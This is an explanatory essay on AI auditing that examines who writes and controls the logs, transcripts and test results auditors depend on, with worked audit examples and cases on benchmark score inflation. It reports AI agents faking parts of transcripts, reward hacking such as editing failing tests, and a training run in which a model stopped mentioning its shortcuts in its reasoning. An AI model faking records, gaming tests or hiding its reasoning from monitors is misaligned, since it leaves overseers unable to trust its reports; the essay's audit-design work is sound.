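# Who controls the logs that an AI audit depends on

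## What an AI audit reads, and who writes it

In an audit, a qualified person systematically examines an organisation's documents, systems and records, then states whether its claims hold or whether it meets a given standard. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, an outside accountant compares a company's books with invoices and bank statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The auditor would be a person or body outside the developer, the company that trains or runs the AI system, and would have secure access to non-public information. They would verify the developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. Little such auditing exists so far. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, developers took part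 in outside assessments voluntarily and most evaluators could use a model only as ordinary users do, though a few had earlier or deeper access.

A bank statement helps a financial auditor because the bank writes it and the audited company cannot easily change it. AI auditors have few records like this. The developer's staff and software write most of the records they read, and the developer stores those records on its own machines and usually picks which ones to show.

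### The kinds of record

Test results are the records the public sees most often. A developer runs its model through a set of tasks before release and reports a score. An auditor can learn little from the score alone, so Brundage and colleagues say it should come with the method, the test questions, the prompts, the scoring rules and the logs of what the model produced.

A log is a record of events that software writes automatically as a system runs. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) say that logs usually contain the model's inputs and outputs, what its tools returned, and details such as times and error codes. The log of a single run by an agent, an AI model that uses tools in a loop to reach a goal, is called a transcript. It lists the agent's actions and their results and sometimes includes its written reasoning. The UK AI Security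 Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* drew on 6,390 transcripts for one study, and many of the transcripts the institute generates are the equivalent of dozens of pages long.

Once a model is on sale, the developer can also keep inference logs, which record what users asked the model and what it answered or did. OpenAI keeps such logs to watch for abuse. They may contain customers' prompts, the model's responses and labels from automatic filters. By default, OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if they are needed to protect against harm. An auditor who arrives two months after an event may therefore find that the logs have been deleted.

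Training-run records cover an earlier stage, the long computation that produces a model. They include the hardware, settings and dates of the run. A compute report gives the total computing power used, normally in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part). The total is based on logs of which machines worked on which job, and Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor check the declared total against those logs. They concede that this is technically hard, and that less intensive audits will probably have to trust the developer's figure.

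Auditors may also ask for incident reports, minutes of meetings and records of decisions, and may interview staff.

### Three writers: staff, software and the agent

The writer of a record is the person or software that creates its entries. Employees write incident reports and summaries of compute use, and they know what their employer would like these to show. The software that writes transcripts and inference logs has no stake in what they show, but it records only what its programmers set it to record.

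For agents, this software is the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log that allowed additions but no deletions, but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log.

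The audited agent can write part of the transcript. For example, a transcript may contain the agent's sentence "I ran the tests and they all pass", followed by the test output, which the harness recorded. Readers confuse the two sources. Dai and colleagues gave transcripts to three AI models, asked them questions about each run, and had them label the evidence behind their answers. The models overstated the share of answers that rested on something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. Agents can also interfere with the record itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, found that agents had faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

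### From capture to publication

Suppose a coding agent works overnight on a test task in a developer's data centre. Its transcript passes through five steps before the public learns anything from it.

The first stage is capture, when the harness writes entries as the run proceeds. The engineers who built or configured the harness control this stage, and their choices can leave unintended gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that if a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the whole message and prompts the model to send just one call. The saved transcript includes neither the rejected message nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, replies went missing in this way or because the harness rejected a call's contents. Across all the harnesses tested, only 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader,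 and SWE-agent had written nearly all of them.

The transcript then goes for storage to servers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer's settings determine who can open it, who can change it and when it is deleted. The main exception is that a business customer using a deployed model may hold the only copy of its conversations.

When an auditor asks for evidence, the developer's staff select the files to hand over. Much of this selection is routine. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues dropped empty and incomplete runs before analysing the remaining 1,247 transcripts. This is sensible for measuring how well a model performs but risky for measuring how often an agent misbehaves, because a safeguard may have cut short the runs in which it did. An auditor may also receive answers and summaries in place of raw files. The material behind METR's *Updated Review of "Risks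 from automated R&D" section*, which reviews part of an Anthropic risk report, included a draft of an internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions.

The developer usually also has a say in redaction, the removal or blacking out of parts of a record. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, but each company could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

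In that project, the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR considers this progress over earlier arrangements. But they did have to approve any non-public facts it included, and until they gave that approval, any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also says its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

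### Why developers hold the records

None of this requires bad faith. Logs are a by-product of running a system, and the system runs on the developer's machines. Keeping a second copy elsewhere costs money because the logs can be very large. Dubois and colleagues gave agents ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges, with up to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, so one model could use up to a billion tokens on one test.

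Trade secrets are another reason. Training data, internal tools and the numbers that make up a trained model are very valuable to competitors, and Brundage and colleagues point out that several rival developers may share one auditor. There is also a security risk, because a detailed account of how a safeguard works can help someone break it. Companies already withhold details of how people might misuse their models to make chemical or biological weapons.

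Users' prompts may contain medical histories, legal problems or business plans. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a service under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI is also testing a system that searches related conversations for signs of misuse. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's in a form that only the customer can unlock, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. For these customers, the developer has no conversations to give an auditor, even if it wants to.

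These are good reasons to restrict access. But the restrictions make the auditor's work harder, because an auditor can't tell from a redacted line whether it hides a trade secret or something embarrassing.

### One claim, five ways to change the finding

In an invented case, a developer claims that its coding agent tries to open files outside its assigned folder in fewer than 1% of test runs. The agent actually tried in 30 of the developer's 1,000 runs, or 3%. An auditor with full transcripts of all 1,000 runs would reject the claim. Each row of the table changes only one of the five steps.

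| Step | What happens | What the auditor counts |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The harness blocks 24 of the attempts and logs neither the attempt nor the block | 6 in 1,000 runs (0.6%) |
| Storage | The servers delete the 500 oldest transcripts on schedule; 26 of the attempts were in those | 4 in 500 runs (0.8%) |
| Selection | Staff send only completed runs; 25 of the attempts were in the 200 runs that stopped early | 5 in 800 runs (0.6%) |
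| Redaction | Staff black out confidential file names, and for 23 of the attempts the folder is no longer clear | 7 confirmed in 1,000 runs (0.7%) |
| Publication | The developer does not approve release of the auditor's figure | 30 in 1,000 runs (3%), but the public sees only the developer's claim |

Every surviving entry is true, yet each of the first four rows seems to confirm a false claim. A careful auditor would catch some of this. Black bars are visible, so the accurate finding in the redaction row is "7 confirmed, 23 unknown". Gaps in the numbering would reveal the missing 500 or 200 runs. But the attempts that the harness never logged leave no trace in the transcripts. To find them, the auditor needs an independent record of the same events, written by someone or something outside the developer's control.

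### Integrity, completeness and truth

People who vouch for a log often fail to distinguish between its integrity, completeness and truth. Suppose a log contains the entry "02:14, test suite run, all tests passed". The entry has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was written. The log is complete if it also contains everything else it should, such as a record of a failed test run at 01:50. The entry is true if the tests did pass at 02:14.

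A log can be free of tampering and still be incomplete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent's log shows no sign of tampering and lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own log, shows four from the same account. The agent's log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the email by a route the log did not cover, or a person may have used the account. In any of these cases, checking the three recorded entries would not have revealed the fourth email. Financial auditors have long distinguished whether recorded events occurred from whether every event was recorded, and Zhao cites an international auditing standard that makes this distinction.

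### Hashes and signatures

The common technical protections for logs deal with integrity, meaning whether a log has been changed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The function SHA-256, for example, turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same text always gives the same hash, and the function is designed to make finding a different text with that hash impractical. An auditor who recorded a log's hash in March can compute it again in June, and if the two match, the log has not changed. This works only if the March hash was stored where the developer could not reach it, because anyone who can replace both the log and the stored hash can make them match again.

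A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the data. The signer keeps one number secret and publishes others related to it. In a toy version, a developer publishes 3 and 33 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a log whose hash is 4, the developer multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, then divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public numbers. Three 16s multiplied together make 4,096, and dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the hash of the log. If someone alters the log and its hash becomes 5, the check fails. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so that an outsider cannot work out the secret number from the public ones.

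Neither device shows whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain, in which each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, to the log of a coding agent called aider. They then made aider's harness write false records as it ran. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it inserted a sentence the model had never produced.

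## Naming the claim, the records that would settle it and their writers

Before opening any log, an auditor has to know what would make the developer's claim true or false. Public statements about AI systems often leave this unclear. Suppose a firm says that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends. An auditor could read the firm's logs for a month and still not know whether a click in a chat window counts as approval, whether one approval may cover ten emails, or which months the claim covers.

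Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only when it specifies four things:

- the policy the agent is supposed to meet, and which version of it;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each;
- the decision rule, which fixes in advance what combination of records leads to what verdict.

The rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action of some kind met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one genuine action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record. Without this third verdict, an auditor would have to treat a gap in the records as either a pass or a breach.

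### The firm that approves every email

Zhao's worked example is an invented firm whose agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them out. An authorization server, a program that issues permissions, logs each permission as a "grant". All external mail passes through a mail gateway, which logs each delivery and computes the hash of each attachment. The firm's policy, P-7 version 3, requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

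The auditable version of the firm's statement is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met P-7, version 3. This is narrower than the original because it excludes emails without attachments, lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once, and covers only one month. Zhao's worksheet keeps the original wording beside the new wording so that nobody mistakes a verdict on the narrow claim for a verdict on the broad one.

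| Record | Writer | Who hands it to the auditor | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The team that runs the agent | What the agent recorded itself sending, and any grant it named |
| Grant log | The authorization server | The firm's identity team | Who approved what, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway | The IT department | What left the firm |

The email tx-19 is an example of compliance. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11 on 4 March, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs.

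Two days later the agent sent tx-23 to a press address, and the gateway logged the delivery. The agent's log contains a confirmation from the user in the agent's own chat window but lists no grant. P-7 requires a grant, and a click in that window does not count as one. The grant log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved the email, and it contains no grant that covers it. So tx-23 broke the policy, which contradicts the March claim. The finding is limited, since the user may well have wanted to send the email.

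The agent's log also lists no grant for tx-31, but the firm had lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao says that reporting a breach would be an error. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. The extra email that the gateway logged and the agent did not is also undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

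No grant turned up for either tx-23 or tx-31. Their verdicts differ only because the grant log is complete for just one of them. If the firm had also lost the log for 6 March, the email that disproves its claim would have been inconclusive too. Before reporting a missing approval, an auditor therefore has to check that the log that should contain it is complete.

### Why one exception refutes and many successes do not support

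Suppose the gateway logged 400 emails with attachments from the agent in March, and the auditor has matched 399 of them to valid grants. If the remaining email is tx-23, the claim is contradicted, and if it is tx-31, the claim is undecidable. The auditor can call the claim supported only after matching all 400 emails and obtaining evidence that the agent could not send email without going through the gateway.

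Zhao proves the point about coverage by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails A and B, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends C, which has no grant, and leaves C out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only this log must return the same verdict for both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" is wrong if the agent sent C and "contradicted" is wrong if it didn't. Signing the log doesn't change this. The gateway's log does record C, so a rule that reads it can distinguish the two histories.

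Zhao's proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. That is slightly optimistic, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness insert sentences the model never produced. Zhao also assumes that independent writers record accurately and that the audited party cannot alter what they write. In the email case, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it, while other teams in the same firm run the authorization server and the gateway. For an outside auditor, the audited party is the whole firm, and one senior manager might have authority over all three teams. Although the three logs have separate writers, an outside auditor could not treat any of them as independent without further evidence.

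### What comes from financial auditing

Most of this is familiar to accountants. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes a standard, *ISAE 3000 Revised*, for assurance work on subjects other than past financial accounts. Under this standard, a practitioner may accept such work only after establishing certain preconditions. The criteria must be suitable, and the practitioner must expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. In Zhao's adaptation, the criteria are the policy and its version, the subject matter is the actions and period, and the evidence is the records.

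Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, explains that reliable criteria let similarly qualified practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "A person approves every external email" is probably not reliable enough, because two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the chat-window click counts as approval.

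Several rules in the standard would be useful in an AI audit as they stand:

- If the preconditions do not hold and the parties cannot fix this, the practitioner must refuse the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it.
- The same applies if the client limits the scope so tightly that the practitioner expects to reach no conclusion.
- The practitioner may not agree to change the terms midway without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. A developer could not, for instance, shorten the period after the auditor had found an exception in it.

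The distinction between whether recorded events occurred and whether the record is complete comes from a different standard, IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019). ACCA, another accountancy body, reproduces wording that also requires recorded events to "pertain to the entity". To test occurrence in the email case, the auditor picks entries in the agent's log and looks for each one in the gateway's log. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the gateway's log and looks for each delivery in the agent's. Only the completeness test turns up the extra email, which stays undecidable because nobody can yet say whether it pertains to the agent.

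### A laboratory's claim about internal use

A frontier laboratory, a company that develops the most capable models, might claim that every model finishes its safety tests before internal use begins. The claim matters because staff often use a model long before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model.

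Developers already publish statements close to this one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its precautions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fuller but narrower account, describing blocking evaluations and a period of restricted deployment "before broader internal availability" of the models as coding agents. The restricted deployment was itself a kind of internal use, so whether the overview's statement is true depends on what "internal use" means.

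Taken literally, the laboratory's claim is false for any model, because nobody can test a model without running it. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a 24-hour testing window during which the model was closed to ordinary agentic work, but a small testing group could use it. The rewritten claim has to say who counts as a tester and which models count. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that earlier work counts only systems available exclusively inside the company. They count any model that does privileged work there, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use it too.

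"Finished" is harder to define. The most concerning behaviours Anthropic saw in Mythos Preview emerged only after its 24-hour window, during monitored internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that, during limited internal use of a model for long tasks, the company saw failures its existing evaluations had not captured, paused access and built new evaluations. Safety testing has no natural end, so the claim can only mean that the model has finished a particular list of tests, and the list will change.

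With those choices made, a fictional laboratory's worksheet might look like the one below, where a "snapshot" is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "No model goes into internal use before it has finished its safety tests." |
| Policy and version | Internal release policy, version 2: a named research leader signs the results of twelve listed tests before a snapshot takes agentic work from anyone outside a listed group of 30 testers |
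| Actions and period | Every agentic request from staff or automated jobs to an unreleased snapshot, 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Decision rule | Contradicted by one genuine request from outside the test group before sign-off; supported if the records cover every machine that could run a snapshot and contain no such request; otherwise undecidable |
| Out of reach | Whether the twelve tests were good enough |

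The records come from more places than in the email case:

| Record | Writer | Who could change it | What the auditor needs it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release policy, with old versions | Policy staff | Anyone with editing rights | The tests and exemptions in force on a given day |
| Register of snapshots | Training software | Engineers who run the training systems | Which snapshots existed, and from when |
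| Test logs | The test harness | The evaluation team | Whether each test ran to the end, and on which snapshot |
| Sign-off | The research leader | The leader and the approval system's administrators | The time of approval |
| Permissions log | Access-control software | Its administrators | Who could use each snapshot, and from when |
| Internal inference log | The software that serves the model | Infrastructure engineers | The earliest request from outside the test group |
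| An outside tester's own notes | The outside tester | The outside tester | The date on which one of the twelve tests finished |

Suppose the training software saved a snapshot on 3 August and the research leader signed the results on 12 August. A request from a product engineer in the inference log on 10 August would contradict the claim, unless the approval system has lost an earlier sign-off. If the log contains no such request before 12 August, the claim is still not supported, because an engineer could have copied the snapshot to a research machine and run it there without the software that writes the inference log.

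This kind of gap exists in practice. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in bespoke or local setups. At ten million requests a month, 0.1% would be 10,000 requests, and a single bad one would make the laboratory's claim false. OpenAI describes its monitoring of Astra models as universal, and an auditor would have to test that coverage claim too.

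The outside tester's notes are the only records written by someone outside the laboratory's control, and they give the date of only one test. With these records, the audit could find the claim "contradicted" or "undecidable" but not "supported". The auditor can see this from the worksheet before starting, and under ISAE 3000 that is the time to ask for better records or decline the work.

A laboratory could also pass by choosing an easy policy, such as one that puts its entire research staff on the list of testers. The law may not prevent this. Delaney and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to follow their own published plans for managing risk but set no minimum standard for those plans. An auditor who applied ISAE 3000's tests of relevance and neutrality would have grounds to reject such a policy as a criterion.

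### What the worksheet leaves out

Zhao has not tested the method. The email case is a teaching example, and nobody has measured how often auditors using the worksheet reach the right verdict. Zhao also sets aside three matters that a professional engagement would have to address.

Materiality is the question of whether an error is large enough to matter to the people relying on the report. ISAE 3000 requires practitioners to consider it, but under Zhao's rule a single unapproved email contradicts the claim, even if it is one in a million. A developer can avoid this by claiming a rate, such as "fewer than 1% of runs", but the decision rule must then specify how to count missing records. If an auditor finds 5 violations in 800 runs and another 200 runs are missing, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 20.5%.

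Auditors also rarely have time to read everything, and the worksheet gives no guidance on sampling. Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests broke the policy and the auditor checks 300 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the 10 is about 74%. A sample with no violations can therefore support a claim about how common violations are, but not a claim that every request followed the policy.

The worksheet also doesn't cover auditor independence. It has a field for the writer of each record but none for who chose and paid the auditor, or whether the auditor hopes to be hired again. ISAE 3000 makes independence a condition of accepting the work.

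A claim such as "Our agent is safe" specifies no policy, period or record, so it doesn't meet Zhao's definition and can't go on a worksheet. Developers who want to defend such a claim can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. An auditor can still take single premises from a safety case, for example that a monitor reads all internal traffic, and put each through a worksheet. Whether the premises together show that the system is safe is a matter of judgement that logs can't settle.

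## Checking the results a laboratory reports about its own models

A developer can make a test result misleading without falsifying any numbers, because its staff decide which version of the model to test, how to run the test and which scores to publish. The score that benefits the developer depends on the test, since a high score on a coding test helps sales, while a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge makes a release easier to defend.

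### Seven choices behind one score

The number of attempts is the simplest of these choices. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on any one attempt. It will score about 10% with one attempt per task, but about 65% if the developer allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds. A developer would prefer the higher figure when advertising a coding model, but might prefer the lower one when reporting a hacking test, even though a real attacker can also try ten times.

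The research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 32 times on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It estimated that even with unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would solve fewer than half of them. When Epoch pooled these runs with runs of other models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. That figure is accurate, but someone who asks one model a question once doesn't get that level of performance.

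Leaving tasks out can also raise a score. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and the developer then drops 20 tasks as faulty. If the model had solved only 2 of those 20, its score rises from 40% to 47.5% (38 of 80). Some of the 20 may be faulty, so the auditor needs to know when and why each task was excluded. An exclusion is much less worrying if staff made it before seeing any results.

Staff can also choose when to stop testing. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. About 18% of runs will score 55% or more by luck. A developer that repeats the test until it gets such a score has a 64% chance of getting one within five runs, and can then report the last run accurately.

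| Choice | How it can move the score | The auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The tested version has different tuning or more computing power than the one on sale | Compare hashes of the two models' files, or rerun the test on the version on sale |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise the share of tasks solved at least once | Recalculate the score for one attempt from the logs of every attempt |
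| Tools | Web search or a code interpreter can turn a failure into a success | Read the harness settings and rerun with the tools that users or attackers would have |
| Prompting effort | Engineers tune prompts for weeks on one test and for an afternoon on another | Ask for all earlier prompts, and give an outside team a fixed time to do better |
| Excluded tasks | Failures leave the total | Restore the excluded tasks and recalculate |
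| Stopping time | Staff stop after a lucky run | Ask for the stopping rule and proof of its date, then count the runs |
| Publication | Readers see only the best of several results | List every run of the test and ask for each score |

The checks in the last two rows need a list of runs compiled by someone outside the evaluation team. Bills for computing time can help, as can the log of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. The developer usually holds these records too, but changing them to match the evaluation team's own list would involve more people.

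### The best of 27 equal models

Choosing the best of several results inflates a score even when every test is fair. Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model, each with a true rating of 1,200. The test adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 1,190 and 1,210.

If the errors follow a bell curve, each variant has about a 97.7% chance of scoring below 1,220. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.977^27, or about 54%, which leaves a 46% chance that at least one scores 1,220 or more. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true value, so the developer will publish a rating about 20 points too high. The average excess is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty.

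An auditor won't find the problem by checking the winner's logs, because its score is genuine. The auditor has to know how many variants the developer tested, or run the winner again on fresh questions, where its expected score is 1,200.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models from the votes of users, who compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Developers could test variants privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. As the paper discloses, several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard.

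To see how much luck mattered, the team submitted two copies of a Cohere model without telling the site they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores' error margins overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise.

That is correct, but a developer that picks the best of many scores benefits from ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues report margins of roughly 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, close to the 10 in the example above.

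The two sides disagree far more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. These figures can't come from the same assumptions, since the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between scores and the second about 27. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the standard deviation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. An auditor should not quote either simulated figure as a measurement of what Meta gained.

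Some of the gain from testing many variants is also real. Two different versions of a larger model that the Cohere team entered scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. This seems fair if the developer then releases the version it tested. Meta apparently did not do this with Llama 4 Maverick. According to a news story, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the model rose to second place on the leaderboard in a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed slightly from the one available to users.

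LMArena also denies that its policy was secret or favoured large companies. It says it published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories during their study, and suspect that only some developers knew they could run several at once.

Fresh votes reduce the error, as LMArena says. If a variant's lucky rating rests on 2,000 votes and users add 2,000 more after release, an excess of 20 points falls to about 10. LMArena planned to mark a score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In the example, a developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label despite an expected excess of 15 points. Calculating the published rating from the fresh votes alone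 would remove the selection effect. A fixed set of test questions receives no new votes, so the excess remains until someone runs a new test.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, then its most powerful reasoning model, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Most rival models scored around 2%. Epoch AI published the results of its own test on 18 April 2025, in which o3 scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that both the model and the test had changed between the two results.

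OpenAI had announced the result for a prerelease version of o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested a prerelease version, said the public model was different and had been tuned for chat and product use. In a statement carried by BusinessGhana, the foundation said every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had attributed the 25% to "aggressive" settings for the computing power used when answering. Epoch also thought OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness.

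The questions differed too. Epoch listed 180 problems in the November 2024 set and 290 in the February 2025 set. If the larger set included all 180 earlier problems, a model that solved 25% of those (45 problems) and none of the 110 new ones would still score 15.5%. In that case, the new questions alone can't explain a fall to 10%, and the rest of the drop must come from the model or the way each side ran it.

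GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) notes that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, so OpenAI had not hidden the lower figure. A reader who saw only the headline figure of 25% would still have expected much more from the product. If OpenAI had reported the model version, computing power, harness and question set with that figure, Epoch could have tested each difference separately.

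### What an outside tester controls

In the o3 test, Epoch chose the question set and ran the evaluation, and OpenAI supplied the model. This arrangement removes the developer's control over attempts, exclusions and publication. It gives less assurance about the model version, because a tester that reaches the model through the developer's servers has to trust that customers get the same one. The tester may also fail to reproduce the developer's best performance. When Epoch's score for another OpenAI model, o3-mini, differed from OpenAI's, Epoch wrote, "We lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*).

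Some testers have had more access in 2026. METR's study of agents at four companies covered internal models and their raw reasoning, though METR depended on the companies to supply both. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Google wrote the report, so an auditor should ask the testers directly what they found, which model version and tools Google gave them, and how much time they had.

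Ownership of the questions also matters. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. An auditor would want a separate score for those 50, though OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained on the others. That score would be imprecise, because chance alone could move it by 12 percentage points either way for a model that solves a quarter of such problems.

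A secret test may not stay secret after its first use. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that serves its own model to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt the model receives there. To test whether such prompts help, they trained a model on data from the site. As the share of this data in the training mixture rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about ratings from human voters. But many laboratory tests are also fixed sets of questions, so training on collected prompts could raise scores on them too. To reduce this risk, the tester can run the model on machines where the developer can't read the prompts, or write new questions for each test.

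### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

A score can also be wrong because the model cheated. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that satisfies the grader without doing the task, for example by editing a failing test instead of fixing the code. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shortcut sometimes appears there. An auditor might therefore count the shortcuts that appear in the reasoning and use that count as a measure of cheating.

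Google has published evidence against relying on a model's written reasoning to reveal shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and no production model came out of it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

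An auditor who counted admissions would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. A fixed multiplier could not have corrected the count, because the share of shortcuts revealed in the reasoning fell from about 89% at the start of training to about 64% at the end.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This is one small experiment, and Google designed the measures. The silent share includes only the shortcuts that Google could detect, so the true share may be higher.

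The audited model writes its own reasoning, so an auditor should treat that reasoning much like a statement from an employee under investigation. An admission such as "I'll change the expected answer so the test passes" is useful evidence, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of honesty, and weaker still if training punished the model for admissions. The auditor should ask whether any reward or penalty during training could have depended on the reasoning, and check the answer against the training code and settings. It is better to count shortcuts from the model's actions, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran, because the harness, not the model, records these.

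Even without such a penalty, some models can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it came out because the relevant test did not yet exist. Other models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) collects press reports that OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

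### Committing to a test plan in advance

A developer can limit its own freedom by fixing the test plan before the first run. The plan would name the exact model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools, the prompts, the reasons for excluding a task and when testing stops. The developer publishes the plan's hash, runs the test and then releases the plan, so anyone can check it against the hash. The developer should add a long random number to the plan before hashing it, or a rival could guess likely plans and check each against the published hash.

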